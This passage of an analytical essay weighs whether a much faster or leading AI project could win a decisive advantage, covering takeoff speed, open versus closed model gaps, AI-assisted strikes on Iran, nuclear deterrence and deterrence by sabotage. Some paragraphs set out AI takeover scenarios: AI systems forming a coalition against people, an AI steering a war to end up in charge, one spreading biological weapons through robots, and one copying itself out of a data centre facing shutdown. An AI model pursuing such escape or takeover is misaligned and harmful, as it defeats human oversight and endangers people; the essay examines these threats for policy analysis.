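Yudkowsky's aliens and Critch's people on the railway platform have no fast machines on their side, so those comparisons are of little use for judging a contest between two countries that both have advanced AI. The comparisons would fit better if one AI system got far ahead of all the others, or if people could not rely on their own systems. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo imagines powerful AI systems forming a coalition and taking control from people, in which case rival AIs of equal speed would offer no protection.

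People may also lose control by matching an opponent's speed. The defenders in the table keep up fully only when their ministers no longer review each decision. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push armies and companies in this direction through small steps that seem sensible, because anyone who refuses to rely on AI will fall behind.

### Better plans and better technology

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI need not be better than people at everything, since strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough. They cite the conquistadors as people who turned fairly small advantages into dominance. They add that small advantages can compound. If two projects start level and one's abilities grow by 12 per cent a month while the other's grow by 10 per cent, the first will be almost three times as capable after five years.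 The gap widens only while the leader keeps growing faster.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that superior planning would achieve as much in war. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) argues that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. For example, an invader might have to cross a mountain range by one of two passes, when the defender has only enough troops to hold one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the invader will run into the troops half the time, however long it thinks. If a campaign depends on five such guesses, the invader will get all five right only once in 32 attempts on average.

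Weisiger notes that Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army in the Ardennes. An AI could perhaps have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed.

This objection is weaker against new technology. An invader whose aircraft can carry its whole army over the mountains does not have to guess which pass is free. Inventions therefore matter more to the argument than clever plans, but they usually require experiments and factories as well as thought.

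Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots, especially when it is new, because today's systems combine impressive abilities with basic mistakes. A program that normally plays the board game Go far better than any professional had a similar weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat it in 14 of 15 games with a tactic that another program had found by playing against it more than a million times. An enemy could rarely practise that much against a military AI unless the enemy had stolen a copy.

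Weisiger considers computer networks the most likely place for an AI to outperform people dramatically, since it might find and exploit flaws much faster than they do. But governments keep some critical systems disconnected from other networks, and he sees no reliable way for an AI to get past that. Such isolation has sometimes failed. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear site, probably on a USB stick, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

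### What a three-month lead is worth

An AI that is far better than its rivals today may lose that lead by next year, so the third premise depends on how long the lead lasts. Bostrom compares the lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Grace, the leading project in the historical technology races Bostrom considers was a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a three-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival began, but the two would go through a ten-year takeoff almost side by side.

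Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a note to Grace's guide, doubts that a small group could get decisively ahead. New technologies normally spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by keeping them secret. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The largest technology companies now spend around $100 billion a year. By the same reasoning, one of them would have to become about 100 times as productive, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2014.

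In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one group a decisive lead. He supposed that the rise of AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have taken over the world. The 1991 Gulf War gives this some support, since an American-led coalition with better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons defeated Iraq's large army in a ground war of 100 hours. A 30-year lead would be equivalent to three years if progress were 10 times faster, or about four months if it were 100 times faster, and leads of that length are fairly common.

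Kokotajlo later realized that in this argument he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. The cars represent projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

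AI models whose weights anyone can download show how closely some followers trail the leaders. According to a Japanese summary on the news site Head Topics, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared each open model with the earliest closed model, available only as a service, that had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared.

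If AI progress ran ten times faster and the gap stayed at 93 days, those three months would contain as much progress as 30 months do now. The length of the gap would depend on when the rival also sped up. The table shows where the leader and the rival would stand one year after the leader's progress becomes ten times faster.

| When the rival becomes ten times faster | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's position | Progress between them, at the old rate |
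|---|---|---|
| Never | About 9 years | About 9 years |
| When it reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 3 months | 30 months |
| At the same moment as the leader | 9 days | 3 months |

A rival that can't speed up soon has no hope of catching the leader. But if the speed-up comes from tools that everyone can buy, a three-month lead shrinks to nine days. Even 30 months of progress is much less than the 30 years Kokotajlo thought would be enough. Research would have to run 120 times faster than it does now to make 30 years of progress in three months.

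The leader also has to use its advantage before it disappears. If both sides take six months to build a new weapon, and the rival finishes designing it three months after the leader, the leader has three months to win before the rival has the weapon too. If the rival has more factories and can build the weapon in three months, both sides get it at the same time.

The present gap between open and closed models is uncertain because it depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI reports an average of three months. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, which developers can't train their models to pass. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla analysis based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The analysis put the gap at 4.4 months, with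 open models doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5.

If those rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the trend may not last, because a follower can copy methods that have already worked for the leader only until it catches up. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. And not everyone who downloads a model can use it. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips.

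Kokotajlo still thinks that one company could gain a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff if, for example, it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start. He also expects research to speed up more than spying and leaks do, so a company might accumulate many ideas before its rivals could steal them. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight its government if it can take control of the government, perhaps by using advanced AI to help it lobby.

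### Faster decisions in war

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, gave the best-known account of how quick decisions win battles. In his view, a combatant repeatedly observes the situation, orients (works out what it means), decides and acts, a cycle soldiers call the OODA loop. A side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change. The opponent then gives orders that fit circumstances that no longer exist, as the slow model did when it made its fatal left turn in Snake. The opponent's command becomes confused and finally paralysed.

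Boyd developed the idea partly from air combat in the Korean War, where American F-86 fighters did well against Soviet-built MiG-15s that could climb faster. He credited the F-86's wide view and powered controls, which let its pilots see more and change direction sooner. But most F-86 pilots were better trained than their opponents, so we can't tell from the results how much of their success was due to the aircraft.

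France in 1940 fits the theory well. German tank commanders made decisions on the spot and kept in touch by radio, while the French supreme commander had no radio at his headquarters. French counter-attacks often came too late, and France asked for an armistice within six weeks. Germany used the same methods to surround whole Soviet armies in 1941, but the Soviet Union had room to retreat and could replace the soldiers it lost. Confusing an enemy's command may not be enough to win if the enemy can recover before the attacker runs out of fuel, troops or time.

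The United States and Israel used AI on a large scale when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven system combined satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence to suggest targets to American officers, with Anthropic's Claude doing part of the reasoning. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that selecting and attacking a target took a few hours, down from as long as 72, and that the attackers carried out about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. People still made the final decision to fire. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the air force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a general who said that AI had cut the time needed to send aircrews intelligence about threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

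Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In the first 24 hours the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Even this speed does not seem to have been enough to paralyse the country. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers under the leadership of Khamenei's son. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

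Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. That may be true even though the fighting continued, because destroying 13,000 targets does not necessarily make an enemy give up. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

Haste also left officers less time to catch mistakes. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to media reports, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to the strike, but the Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation.

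The war is limited evidence about much faster minds, because AI mainly sped up processing intelligence and choosing targets, and aircraft still had to fly to them. After the first day, the attackers hit an average of about 320 targets a day for five weeks, presumably in part because they had prepared the opening strikes in advance. People also still decided the war's aims, and a better strategist might have achieved more with the same speed.

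### Hidden weapons and political control

Even a side that wins every battle may be unable to use its advantage against a country with nuclear weapons, which is one of the main objections to the fourth premise. Weisiger argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single one could do intolerable damage. He therefore thinks no rational government would try to destroy them all in a surprise attack. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden warheads would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all.

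People who expect more from AI reply that it might invent sensors that can track submarines, tiny drones that can reach missile sites unseen, or defences that can stop any surviving missiles. The attacker's chances would then be better than 37 per cent, because a sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the others. But the attacker could not test the whole plan beforehand, and a defender with its own fast AI could look for new ways to hide.

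An AI might also accept a risk that a government would refuse. One participant in the discussion under Grace's guide suggested that the United States would probably have declined an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but that an AI that cared mainly about the very distant future might have taken it. Other participants disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, before any other country had them. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

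Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Weisiger expects AI to give an attacker advantages over them, such as swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences. He doubts that these advantages would be decisive against an advanced army. In Ukraine both sides have responded to drones by jamming their signals and hanging nets. Any weapon that works well becomes an obvious target, so an army has to keep replacing it. An army that has 30,000 drones, loses 1,000 a day and builds 500 a day will run out in 60 days. Better tactics might reduce the losses, but the army would need more factories to build drones faster.

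Winning battles also does not guarantee political control. Weisiger points out that the United States had enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the kind of government it wanted in either country. He does not believe that even the best-worded AI message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and he thinks people who suspect AI propaganda may resist more fiercely. He published this three months before the attack on Iran, where overwhelming firepower has again failed to produce the political result the attackers wanted.

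Weisiger writes about countries that use AI, but an AI acting for itself might not need to win a war. In Grace's discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could advise one side in a war between people on strategy and somehow be in charge when the war ended. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that takes over robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and then rebuilds without needing to hurry. An AI that could manage without people would have no need to govern them, so the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq would be weak evidence about its chances. But it would need machines that could run power stations and chip factories without human help, and nobody has built enough of these.

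Speed is not the main advantage in either story. An adviser succeeds by understanding people, and the robots' owner could prepare its attack slowly as long as nobody noticed. A faster mind could consider more plans and react sooner if something went wrong, but a slower one might succeed in the same way.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that could not defeat a much faster AI might still be able to stop a rival from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments threaten to sabotage any project that seems about to produce a superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe MAIM is already the default, because no major power would wait while a rival gained the means to dominate it or lost control of a dangerous AI.

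A government would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly tamper with the training data or chips, or openly use a cyberattack to disable the data centre's cooling or power. As a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think moving underground would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, and to let AI inspectors check what is running there without revealing other secrets.

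This kind of threat could work even against a mind that thinks much faster than its opponents, because the mind would stop running if its data centre lost power. For a mind at k = 10,000, the half hour that a missile takes to arrive from another continent is almost seven months of subjective time, but thinking alone can't move the data centre. The AI might try to copy itself elsewhere. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a model the size of Kimi K2.6 in about seven minutes, but the copy would still need enough chips to run on.

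Other governments have to discover the project in time to respond. Suppose a government needs 60 days to detect unusual activity, find out what it means and decide what to do. In that time, the project makes two months of progress at today's rate, 20 months if research has become ten times faster, and more than 16 years if it has become 100 times faster. It is therefore safest to act before research accelerates, when a government has the least evidence that it needs to.

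Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that the threat would be believable. Each government would have to be convinced that superintelligence was close, that its rivals thought so too, and that those rivals would risk a war to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the arrangement as stable only if each side can see and disable the other's project. Its precedents include the Allies' sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War.

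Mowshowitz also questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve. But if the leader is only three months ahead, stopping it for 93 days would let its rival catch up. The rival would then become the target. If each side kept disabling whichever project was ahead, both would progress more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts the same result from mutual deterrence.

Secret sabotage may become harder, however, as AI systems take over more of a project's work and check it for errors. If cyberattacks stopped working too, governments could rely only on the threat of missiles, a situation *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. A government might then have a few days to choose between bombing another nuclear power and letting it take a lead that could be permanent.

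Governments could gain time by letting each other see more of their work. *AI 2040*, a plan that Kokotajlo wrote with several others and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, has the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels forced to race. If inspectors cut the time to detect and respond to a project from 60 days to 10, a project running ten times faster than today's would make about three months of progress before anyone acted, instead of 20 months. The governments could respond that quickly only if they had already agreed on what the inspectors should look for and what would happen if they found it.
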